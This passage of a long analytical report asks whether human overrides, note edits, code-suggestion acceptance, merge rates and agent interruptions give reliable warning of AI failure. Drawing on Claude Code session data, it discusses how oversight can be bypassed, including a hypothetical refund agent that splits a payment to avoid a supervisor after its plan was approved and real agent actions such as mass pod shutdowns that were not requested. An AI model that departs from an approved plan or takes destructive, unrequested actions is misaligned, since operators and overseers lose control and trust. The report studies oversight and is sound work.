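The detector also needed a lot of data. With 4,000 images in each sample, it detected a 40% increase in the proportion of male patients, but with 500 it detected none of the increases the researchers tried. A small clinic might need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, separated harmless changes from harmful ones more directly. They altered 2,000 chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring them or adding noise, and ran two public classifiers on the results. A monitor of the classifiers' internal representations raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a monitor of their outputs did so in 52%. The researchers then changed the internal representations in a way that could not affect the outputs. The internal monitor raised an alarm in all six of these tests,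 and the output monitor raised none.

Which kind of monitor worked better depended on the kind of deterioration being predicted. The change in the average predicted probability best predicted how much the Brier score (a measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the truth) worsened. The internal signals predicted this no better than a guess based on the average deterioration, but one of them ranked first for predicting the loss of AUC. An operator would therefore have to decide which kind of deterioration matters before choosing a monitor. Both classifiers also fell short of the minimum accuracy the researchers had set in advance, so the exact figures may not carry over to a model good enough for clinical use.

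*CheXstray* (Soin, 2022), an earlier study, had more encouraging results. It combined image metadata, image features and predicted probabilities into a drift measure that correlated with a chest X-ray model's true AUC. But such a correlation depends on which changes occur during the test, and Badea's harmless alterations show how easily it can break down.

Output monitoring doesn't detect errors that leave the overall mix of answers unchanged. If a model starts missing ten more cancers a week and wrongly flagging ten more healthy patients, the number of cancers it reports stays the same.

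### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Many models attach a probability to each answer. If a model is calibrated, answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and an operator can estimate the number of errors by adding up each answer's probability of being wrong. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) sets out the calculation. Suppose a calibrated model flags 100 claims as fraudulent, each with a 90% probability of fraud, and passes 900 claims, each with a 2% probability. The operator can expect about 10 of the flagged claims to be honest and about 18 of the passed claims to be fraudulent. Unlike a count of corrections, this calculation estimates how many failures were missed.

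The estimate is reliable only if the confidence scores are well calibrated, which operators can check only on past labelled data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that methods based on average confidence tend to overestimate accuracy when conditions change. These overestimates would reassure operators when they most need a warning.

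Garg and colleagues reduced the problem by using labelled data to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of answers below it equals the model's error rate. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold is set so that 10% of its answers fall below it. If 15% of answers on new data fall below the same threshold, the estimated error rate is 15%. Across several image and language datasets, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. The method still assumes that the old threshold suits the new data, and their proof implies that it must fail for some kinds of change in the data.

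A more recent tool calibrates a model's confidence separately for each type of answer. This matters when failures are rare, because a model that calls every patient healthy can be almost 100% accurate and miss every case of disease. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) compared the tool's estimates with true performance in 6,572 test settings. Compared with other methods, the tool cut estimation error by 43% in real-world classification tasks and by more than half in outlining objects in images. Operators cannot tell from these relative figures how far off a particular estimate will be.

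Rabanser and colleagues measure AI agents' calibration separately from their discrimination, which is whether agents are more confident on tasks they complete successfully than on tasks they fail. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer choose which tasks to check. Confidence is also a poor guide to misalignment. The agent that splits a $180 refund to avoid a supervisor could be justifiably very confident that both payments will go through.

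### Human corrections as labels

A correction comes from someone who has looked at the case, so it seems closer to a true label than a drift alarm or a confidence score. But treating corrections as true labels assumes that the reviewer's final version is right and that the reviewed cases resemble the rest, and both assumptions often fail.

The selective-labels problem is that only some cases receive a label, and those cases are not a random sample. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans. Suppose the retailer's employees review only the 375 large refunds in every 1,000 proposals and find every error among them. The agent is wrong on 2% of the large refunds and 8% of the small ones. The error rate measured from the labels is 2%, but the true rate is about 5.8%. If the agent got worse only at small refunds, the true rate could rise much further while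 the measured rate stayed at 2%.

The problem is most severe when nobody reviews any outputs in a category. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals cannot audit disagreements between AI and radiologists once radiologists stop reading the X-rays that AI calls normal. It suggests having radiologists read a random selection of those X-rays.

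Missing labels can also make a system look worse than it is. Software at a New York health system drafted replies to all patient messages, including the 80% that received no response. According to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), staff used 19.4% of the drafts overall. An unused draft may have been bad, or the message may not have needed an answer. Use rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the model's instructions, so the rate may depend on draft quality. However, the logs did not measure whether the replies were correct.

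The second distortion arises because reviewers start from the model's answer. If they miss an error, the label records the wrong answer as correct, so a model can seem more accurate only because its reviewers have become less careful. Training on those labels would teach the model to repeat the missed errors.

*A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) evaluates note-writing software built by Included Health, a telehealth company, by comparing the software's drafts with the notes that clinicians submitted. The paper treats the submitted notes as ground truth because clinicians must review every draft thoroughly. The drafts and final notes were very similar in meaning. That could indicate accurate drafts, but the notes would also have matched perfectly if clinicians had signed every draft without reading it.

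### Edits to AI-drafted clinical notes

AI scribes listen to a conversation between doctor and patient and draft a note for the doctor to edit and sign. The doctors' edits produce a large amount of data, which several companies and hospitals have proposed using to measure quality. *KnowBench* (2026), from the vendor Knowtex, builds a benchmark on clinicians' corrections.

The best available comparison of edits with errors comes from a pilot at the University of California, Davis. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 physicians to rate a sample of their own AI-drafted notes for omissions, invented facts and other errors. The vendor separately reported how much of each note the physicians had changed. Both figures were available for three specialties with more than a handful of notes:

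| Specialty | Median share of words changed | Range of quality scores (4 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Family practice | 8.3% (571 notes) | 1.8 to 4 (182 notes) |
| Internal medicine | 9.5% (364 notes) | 1.4 to 4 (115 notes) |
| Otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat) | 34.4% (21 notes) | 4 for every note (26 notes) |

The otolaryngologists rewrote the most but reported no harmful errors. Only three of them took part, and the edit data and ratings did not come from the same set of notes, so this is weak evidence about otolaryngology, but it is a clear example of heavy editing without reported errors. Across the whole pilot, physicians edited 85% of notes, while 68% of the rated notes received the top score. If the two samples were comparable, at least half of all notes were edited despite having no error that the physicians considered risky.

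Physicians also varied widely in how much they edited, with the average share of words changed ranging from 1.9% to 69.3%. In a different group of clinicians, *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) classed 13.5% as high-intensity editors, who removed about eight times as many everyday terms as moderate editors did. A clinic's edit rate could therefore fall noticeably because one heavy editor was away.

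Most of the edits clinicians make to AI-drafted notes concern medical content rather than style. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) classified 713 edits in 200 notes. Forty percent involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medication, while only 7% involved tone or degree of certainty.

Even an edit to a note's medical content may not mean that the model made a mistake. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed 30,000 visits and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained information that the model could not have known from its inputs. For instance, a doctor might add a test result that arrived later. When the researchers trained models on simulated edits of this kind, the models invented more details. Removing the unsupported edits and those that reflected personal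 taste largely prevented this. All the researchers have ties to Abridge, which develops AI scribes, and they used a language model to sort the edits. Clinicians also edit for other reasons. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, those whose notes received more scrutiny for billing and legal purposes reported spending more effort on corrections and rewriting.

Edits that seem important to the person making them may have little effect on quality. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a system called g-AMIE, which interviews patients and drafts notes for a doctor to approve. The supervising doctors saw a clinically significant reason to edit 40% of the material they reviewed, which included notes by human clinicians. An independent panel found no statistically significant improvement after the edits.

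Audits can find the errors that clinicians leave in place, but their results depend heavily on the standard used. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and used language models to check the 565 resulting notes. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes, including physical examinations recorded for telephone consultations. Changing only the checking model's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in a sample contained a failure. A hospital that wants to know whether its edit rate follows its error rate must therefore keep the audit standard fixed, because a stricter audit can make the scribe appear to have got worse.

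### Disagreement in radiology and the missing forecast

Radiologists' disagreements with AI are easier to count than edits to a note, but the overall rate still depends on how often the AI reports a problem. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), which studied an AI system that looks for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), therefore separates disagreements with positive results from disagreements with negative ones. Suppose radiologists reject 10% of positive results and 1% of negative ones. If the mix of cases changes and the share of positive results rises from 10% to 20%, overall disagreement rises from 1.9% to 2.8%, even though the AI and the radiologists are as accurate as before.

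Mayo Clinic has the kind of data needed to test whether such rates give early warning. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. For four of them, radiologists can formally accept an output, send it for rework or reject it. But the faults it reports were found in other ways. Two algorithms stopped receiving images, and staff noticed when the weekly number of runs fell to zero. A third kept crashing on large images from new scanners. Specialists reported the crashes one by one, but the team identified the cause only in an annual review.

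The only anomaly in the radiologists' responses was a sudden jump in the number of responses, which Mayo traced to a new user responding to the wrong algorithm's results. Cook and colleagues do not report whether rejections rose before any algorithm became less accurate. Radiologists can also use a result without formally accepting it, so the log is incomplete.

None of these studies shows an override or edit rate rising before a measured drop in a model's performance, so they provide no estimate of how much warning such a rise would give. UC Davis is investigating how its vendor's metrics correlate with physicians' ratings, which would be a useful test of whether heavily edited notes contain more errors. To test whether the metrics can predict a decline, UC Davis would also need to repeat both measurements over time and include a period in which the software got worse. *Artificial Intelligence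 in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* already lists override rates among the indicators that hospitals should monitor.

Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the share of notes that physicians leave unedited and the share they edit heavily, as a sign of changes in physicians' vigilance. This more modest use of edit data treats the edit rate as a measure of the reviewers, which is easier to defend than treating it as a measure of the model.

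### What regulators ask operators to record

Official texts generally require or recommend monitoring, and some require that people be able to override a system, but they don't explain how to interpret the number of overrides.

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which Gaube and colleagues describe as a way to reduce risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system, and the article mentions automation bias. Other articles require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organisations that use them to keep the logs for at least six months. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. These provisions do not require anyone to report an override rate or measure how many errors overseers miss.

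Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these duties were to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest, or August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

The US Food and Drug Administration requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices. If a doctor overrides a wrong result before it causes harm, the manufacturer may have nothing to report. The agency's principles for good machine-learning practice include monitoring the performance of deployed models, and in September 2025 it asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in actual use.

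The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) comes closest to treating overrides as part of monitoring. It recommends that monitoring plans include ways to collect user feedback and to let people appeal or override decisions. The framework is voluntary and leaves organisations to decide how to count overrides and whether to check which were justified.

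## Acceptance rates of code suggestions

Programming tools record people's decisions in more detail than most note-writing software does. Code also has a timestamped change history, so researchers can check what happened to accepted suggestions weeks or months later.

### How tools measure acceptance and retention

A completion tool shows suggested code in grey while a programmer types. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing a key, usually Tab, and rejects it by pressing another key or typing on. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, describe the log that GitHub kept for Copilot. It recorded each suggestion shown, whether the user accepted it, and whether the accepted text was still there after 30 seconds and after 2, 5 and 10 minutes. This gives two rates:

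acceptance rate = suggestions accepted / suggestions shown,

retention rate = accepted suggestions still unchanged after a set time / suggestions accepted.

Over four weeks, the average user in the study saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504 of them, or 27%. Ten minutes after acceptance, 241 of the 504 were unchanged, a retention rate of 48%. The rate rises to 76% if it includes suggestions the user had changed by less than a third.

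Neither the acceptance rate nor the retention rate measures correctness. A suggestion that the programmer never noticed counts as rejected, and one with a hidden bug counts as retained until someone finds the bug.

Makers of coding agents measure retention over longer periods. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, tracks the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals (Heule and Katz, *Continually improving our agent harness*). It calls this fraction the Keep Rate and uses it to compare versions of its product. Heule and Katz interpret code that was not kept as a sign that the agent's first attempt was poor. Cursor also has a language model read users' replies, since a user who pastes in an error message is probably reporting a failure.

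### What acceptance predicted

Ziegler and colleagues, who all worked at GitHub, wanted to know which of these measures best reflected how productive Copilot's users felt. They emailed a survey to 17,420 users of the free preview and matched 2,047 responses to usage logs. Users rated their agreement with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the ratings into one score.

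Among the 1,780 users with enough data, acceptance rate had the highest correlation with this score of any measure, at 0.24, and accounted for about 6% of the variation between users. The correlation was only 0.06 for retention after 30 seconds and zero for retention after ten minutes. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a rough draft that needs changes can be as useful as a perfect but obvious line. They recommend acceptance rate for coarse monitoring, but not as the only measure of quality.

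The study did not test whether the accepted code worked. The closest survey item was whether users thought their code was better than it would have been without Copilot. A more recent survey, *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), has the same limitation. In it, the number of lines people typically accepted at once explained more of their perceived productivity than any other single factor, but still only a little.

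In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar, Chen and colleagues gave 243 people programming tasks and randomly assigned them to one of several AI models or to none. Better models helped people finish tasks faster. Acceptance rates were related to how helpful people found the model, but not reliably to how well they performed. Mozannar and colleagues point out that acceptance is still a tempting substitute for performance, because companies can log it much more easily than they can measure how long tasks take.

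Acceptance rates may still reflect large differences in capability between models. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports figures from Cursor in which more expensive models had higher acceptance rates. But users choose their model and may have given the expensive ones different work, which could also affect the rates.

### How acceptance changes when quality does not

A hypothetical tool shows 1,000 suggestions a week, half for routine code and half for difficult code. Developers accept 40% of the routine suggestions and 20% of the difficult ones, and 5% of each kind contain a fault. The table shows how three changes affect the acceptance rate while the share of faulty code stays at 5%.

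| Situation | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Difficult code grows from half to four-fifths of the work | 1,000 | 240 | 24% |
| The tool splits each suggestion and shows the rest only if the user accepts the start | 1,300 | 600 | 46% |
| Half of the suggestions go to new users, who accept 40% | 1,000 | 350 | 35% |

Ziegler and colleagues give splitting a suggestion as an example of a change that would raise the acceptance rate without helping users. A tool could also raise its rate by hiding the suggestions that people tend to ignore. In *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), the suggestions with the highest predicted chance of rejection included single characters, such as a bracket, and the ends of half-typed words.

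Acceptance rates differ enough between tasks and users to matter. American Copilot users accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends and 21.2% during working hours. Acceptance depended more on who was coding and whether they usually worked at that time than on the day itself, which made little difference. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that maintainers merged 68% of agents' security-related pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in Python and 57% in TypeScript. At those rates, if an agent's work moved from 80% Python to 80% TypeScript, its overall merge rate would fall from 66% to 59%.

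*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that acceptance can depend heavily on things other than the suggestion. The study used about 66,000 logged suggestions from 113 developers at a large technology company. Its model was given the past behaviour of the developer and the project, and the version of the editor, but nothing about the suggested code. It predicted acceptance with 92% accuracy on a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions.

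### Accepted code and correct code

Programmers can be wrong about the code they accept. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in which people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an earlier experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people with an assistant produced only about 10% more security bugs. Both experiments used models that are now several years old, and because they compared people with and without an assistant, they cannot show whether those who accepted more suggestions wrote worse code.

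*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The researchers recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with Claude models.

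Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's outputs. All of them said they modified AI-generated code, 56% said they often had to make major changes, and three-quarters said they read every line. In this case, a low acceptance rate went with careful review and finished work that looked no worse than work done without AI.

The trial also shows why perceived productivity is a weak test of an acceptance rate. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

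That slowdown may no longer hold. In February, METR (2026) reported on a later experiment with 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new participants finished 4% faster, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent estimated a threefold speed-up from AI. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much AI added to the value of their work.

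Some developers in the later experiment also said they now chose tasks that suited AI agents. Such a shift would raise an acceptance rate even if the agents stayed the same.

### Why maintainers reject agents' pull requests

Agents now write whole pull requests, and the merge rate serves as their acceptance rate. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compared 567 pull requests written with Claude Code with 567 written by people. Maintainers merged 84% of the Claude Code requests and 91% of the human ones. Of the rejected Claude Code requests, only 4.4% failed for clearly technical reasons, such as a bug or an overly complex design.

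*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found more agent failures, but they still accounted for a minority of rejections. Of 353 rejected pull requests from several agents, 36% showed a clear failure by the agent, 31% had another cause, and 33% had too little information to tell. The studies summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) list some of the other causes, including reviewers abandoning the request and requests that duplicated existing work.

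Rejections also mean different things for different agents. Clear failures accounted for 48% of rejections for OpenAI's Codex but 24% for Devin, an agent that works with little supervision. If both had the same rejection rate, Codex would have about twice as many known failures as Devin.

A merge can be equally uninformative, because many merges provide no evidence that anyone examined the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues in which 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

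### What happens after merging

Merged pull requests often contain problems that software can detect. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) ran an automatic code checker on 239 merged pull requests in which agents had reorganised existing code. It found at least one new warning in 54% of them, although more than half of those also removed old warnings. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found 29 instances of one security weakness in Codex's accepted pull requests and no weaknesses in its rejected ones, but there were probably few rejected ones to search because maintainers reject few of Codex's pull requests. Such warnings are not confirmed faults. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) ran a similar check on 1,210 merged bug fixes and concluded that a merge does not reliably reflect code quality.

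Later repairs are better evidence of failure than acceptance rates. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for pull requests that fixed a fault in an earlier one within 30 days. Two people checked a sample of possible fixes, and a language model that agreed well with them checked the rest. Of 4,505 merged pull requests by agents, 4.5% were followed by such a fix. Within the same projects and period, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' work as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The rates of fixes are minimums because they exclude faults that nobody noticed within 30 days.

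In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) measured reverts (developers undoing a change) over 90 days. The table combines Kraishan's merge and revert figures with the fix rates from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues.

| Agent | Merged | Reverted within 90 days | Fixed within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% | 3.2% |
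| Devin | 54% | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% | 3.5% |

Agents with higher merge rates tended to have fewer reverts but more fixes. Codex had the highest merge rate, the fewest reverts and the most fixes. Whether high acceptance appears to indicate good code therefore depends on whether one measures quality by reverts or by fixes.

The fix rates are probably more accurate than the revert rates. Kraishan identified reverts from the wording of later commits (saved changes) to the file that each pull request had changed most, so some of those reverts may have undone a different change. But five agents are too few to establish a relation, developers give the agents different work, and Claude Code's fix rate comes from only 63 pull requests.

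Estimates of long-term retention depend just as much on the method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and analysed them in 88 ways. Code from agents under closer human supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. Developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when the analysis treated every line as independent, but in only 3 when it allowed for the similarity of lines within a project.

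Even a reliable retention rate would be hard to interpret, because developers change code to add features as well as to fix faults. For this reason, Rahman and Shihab treated a change as neither good nor bad in their earlier study. Cursor's assumption that code was poor if it was not retained is more reasonable over minutes or hours than over months.

### Whether falling acceptance comes before failures

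Among these studies, only Jiang and colleagues offer a hint that acceptance falls as a tool deteriorates. Developers accepted fewer suggestions in newer versions of the editor. The company attributed this to drift, meaning that programming libraries had changed while the model had learned from older code. But it also said that newer editors tended to come with newer models, which does not fit this explanation well. Nobody checked whether the suggestions had become less correct, or whether developers were accepting more faulty code.

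Takerngsaksiri and colleagues tested whether the amount of review before a merge predicted a later fix, which is closer to an early warning. Across all projects, pull requests that later needed a fix had received slightly less review. Within a single project, they had received more. A pull request with about ten times as many review items as another had 2.4 times the odds of a later fix, and one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds.

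Both results make sense if projects differ mainly in their detection rates. Thorough projects review more and leave fewer faults to fix later. Within one project, where reviewing habits vary less, a long review more often means the change was hard to get right. Similarly, hospital doctors' override rates were more informative when the doctors were responding to the same warning.

The within-project result supports using corrections to decide which merged changes to recheck, but the signal from review is weak. If the relation holds for smaller differences, doubling the number of review items would raise a 4.5% chance of a later fix to just under 6%. People may also look more closely at heavily reviewed changes after merging, and so be more likely to find their faults. Predicting from the code itself may work somewhat better. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a model that predicted later modification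 from the content of each change, with an AUC of 0.671.

These studies compare individual pull requests. None followed one tool's acceptance rate from month to month to check whether a fall came before a rise in defects, so a falling rate has not been shown to give advance warning. Researchers could test this on public data, since GitHub records the date of every merge, rejection and later fix. They would need to compare each project with its own past and account for changes in the type of work. Maintainers merged 83% of Codex's pull requests, but about one in 18 of those merged needed a fix within a month, so a high acceptance rate does not rule out failures.

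## Records of AI agents and assistants in use

Maintainers judge a pull request after the agent has finished it. Logs of agent sessions also record what people did while the agent was working, such as interrupting it or switching off its permission prompts. Much of the published session data comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how the figures look.

### Interruptions and experience in Claude Code

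Anthropic reported in February 2026 that people with about ten sessions of Claude Code experience interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, from when it starts until it stops. Experienced users also checked fewer actions before they ran. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran the agent with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions users did so more than 40% of the time.

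Anthropic's explanation connects the two trends. New users who approve each action can reject a bad one at the prompt, so they seldom need to interrupt, while users who have turned the prompts off can only interrupt. For example, a developer might reject four actions and interrupt once per session, then switch to automatic approval and interrupt three times. A dashboard of interruptions would show them tripling and a dashboard of rejections would show them falling to zero, but the developer's total corrections would have fallen from five to three.

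Longer turns could also raise the interruption rate without any change in how people supervise. A user with a 5% chance of interrupting in any 45 seconds, about the median turn length, has a 9.75% chance of interrupting a 90-second turn. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on more challenging tasks, which could well mean longer turns, but its post does not compare turn lengths by experience.

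Anthropic also suggests that experienced users have a better sense of when to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue instead that overseeing an AI system gradually makes people worse at it, based on a review of research in which prolonged use of automation weakened people's vigilance and critical thinking. The interruption rate isn't enough to tell which view is right, because it doesn't show which interruptions were justified or how many bad actions each group let through.

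The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The automatic-approval figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These users may have trusted the agent more than casual users did from the start.

Corrections can also fall because the agent has improved, since a more capable agent should need fewer of them. This is the favourable explanation for the drop from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff. A doubled success rate supports it, but only for the most difficult of four categories of work. The intervention figure appears to be an average over all sessions, so the two figures may not cover the same tasks.

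If users gain experience while the agent improves, the two effects on the interruption rate can offset each other. Suppose a company's developers go from interrupting 5% of turns to 9% as they gain experience, and a better model then cuts interruptions by 39%, the same proportion as among Anthropic's staff. The rate ends up at 5.5%, so a manager would see almost no change even though both the developers' habits and the agent had changed a great deal.

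### Where people are involved

Anthropic's data also suggests that people supervise complex work less closely than simple work. Anthropic had Claude judge whether a person was involved in each of nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from its business customers and other developers. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none. If people do supervise complex work less closely, corrections may come disproportionately from the work that is easiest to check.

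Agents can also reduce interruptions by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. If an update made the agent ask before starting on a doubtful approach, users would interrupt less often even if the agent's first ideas were no better. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

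### A claim that interventions predict failure

Prefactor, which sells monitoring software for agents, states in *Detecting Agent Quality Decay in Production* that Anthropic identified the human intervention rate as the most predictive leading indicator of agent failure. According to the article, a rise in this rate from 5% to 12% over two weeks "reliably predicts" a quality incident in the following week. If true, this would be the most direct evidence yet that corrections increase before failures.

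The article does not name the study it relies on. Anthropic's February post does not contain the result, because Anthropic did not track quality incidents in that work or test whether interventions in one week predicted failures in the next. The closest figures in the post are that new users interrupted 5% of turns and experienced users interrupted 9%. Anthropic interprets the higher rate as a possible sign of active monitoring, which is almost the opposite of a warning that the agent is failing.

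Prefactor suggests an alert when the intervention rate stays 50% above its monthly average for two days. Experienced Claude Code users intervene 80% more often than new users. A company could therefore set off the alert by moving an agent from a team of beginners to an experienced team, even if the agent itself hadn't changed.

The claim would be fairly easy to test. About 245 outputs in each period are enough to detect a rise from 5% to 12%, by the formula for statistical power given earlier. Prefactor sensibly advises companies to record how often each alert corresponds to a real problem. That would reveal false alarms, but companies would also need to count the incidents that came without an alert.

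### Permission prompts and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic published these figures in August 2026 and took them as a sign that people click through prompts by habit but examine plans.

That reading is plausible, especially since paid testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands. But part of the gap would exist even if people read prompts and plans with equal care, because most prompts concern routine commands and a plan contains many more choices to disagree with. A developer may also reject a reasonable plan to refine it, since changes are easy to make before the work has started.

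A single rejection rate for plans and prompts would mostly hide changes in how often users reject plans. Suppose a typical session has one plan and 50 prompts. At the rates Anthropic reports, users would reject 3.7% of all requests. If plans became much worse and users rejected 60% of them, the combined rate would rise only to 4.1%.

Even a separate rate for plans would not detect an agent that proposes a good plan and then departs from it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The retailer's refund agent could propose to refer a $180 refund to a supervisor, get that plan approved, and then split the payment in two. The log would contain an accepted plan and no correction.

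The rejection rate for prompts is just as hard to interpret. If users in ordinary work catch dangerous commands at the testers' rate of 13.6% and reject 3% of prompts, anywhere from 0% to 22% of the commands shown could be dangerous. The true share is surely far below 22%, since most coding commands are harmless, but the rejection rate adds very little to that estimate.

The 97% also leaves out commands that never produced a prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways users avoid constant approval requests. They can run the agent in a sandbox isolated from the rest of the system, or use a setting that skips all permission checks. Users can also write rules that let particular kinds of command run without a prompt.

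By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let commands skip the permission prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic judged that nearly all of these users' rules were broad enough to allow almost any command in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. As more commands skip the prompt, the approval rate covers a smaller and possibly different part of the agent's work.

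### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least comparable in severity to deleting rows from a production database. The figure was 2.4% for sessions in auto mode, where a classifier approves or blocks most commands.

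These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on both how much harm occurred and how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. The table shows how the same shares could arise if both modes were equally risky, assuming the systems flagged every harmful session.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
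| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Something like this could happen if the safety systems often flagged auto-mode sessions for dangerous commands that the classifier had already blocked. Anthropic does not report how many sessions of each kind the systems flagged, or what share of all sessions these made up. The comparison could also be biased against auto mode, because people use it for longer tasks, which give the agent more chances to do damage. Comparing similar work might therefore favour auto mode even more.

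Users also chose their own mode, and a model did the grading, so the comparison is weaker evidence for auto mode than the experiment with planted commands. It still suggests that serious failures get through manual approval in ordinary use. The log would have recorded the harmful commands as approved, unless a broad permission rule let them run.

Anthropic could use the same data to test the claim that few corrections mean a system is safe, by comparing how often users had rejected prompts in the harmful sessions and in similar harmless ones. The August post does not make this comparison.

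Auto mode replaces most human rejections with classifier decisions. Anthropic describes three cases among its own staff in which the classifier stopped a serious mistake. In one, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. A count of human rejections would have missed this case, because the classifier acted first.

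A count of the classifier's blocks is as ambiguous as a count of human overrides. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one blocked action. Anthropic calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. Without knowing how many of the blocked actions were dangerous, we could equally read it as a sign of too many false alarms.

### How users rated disempowering conversations

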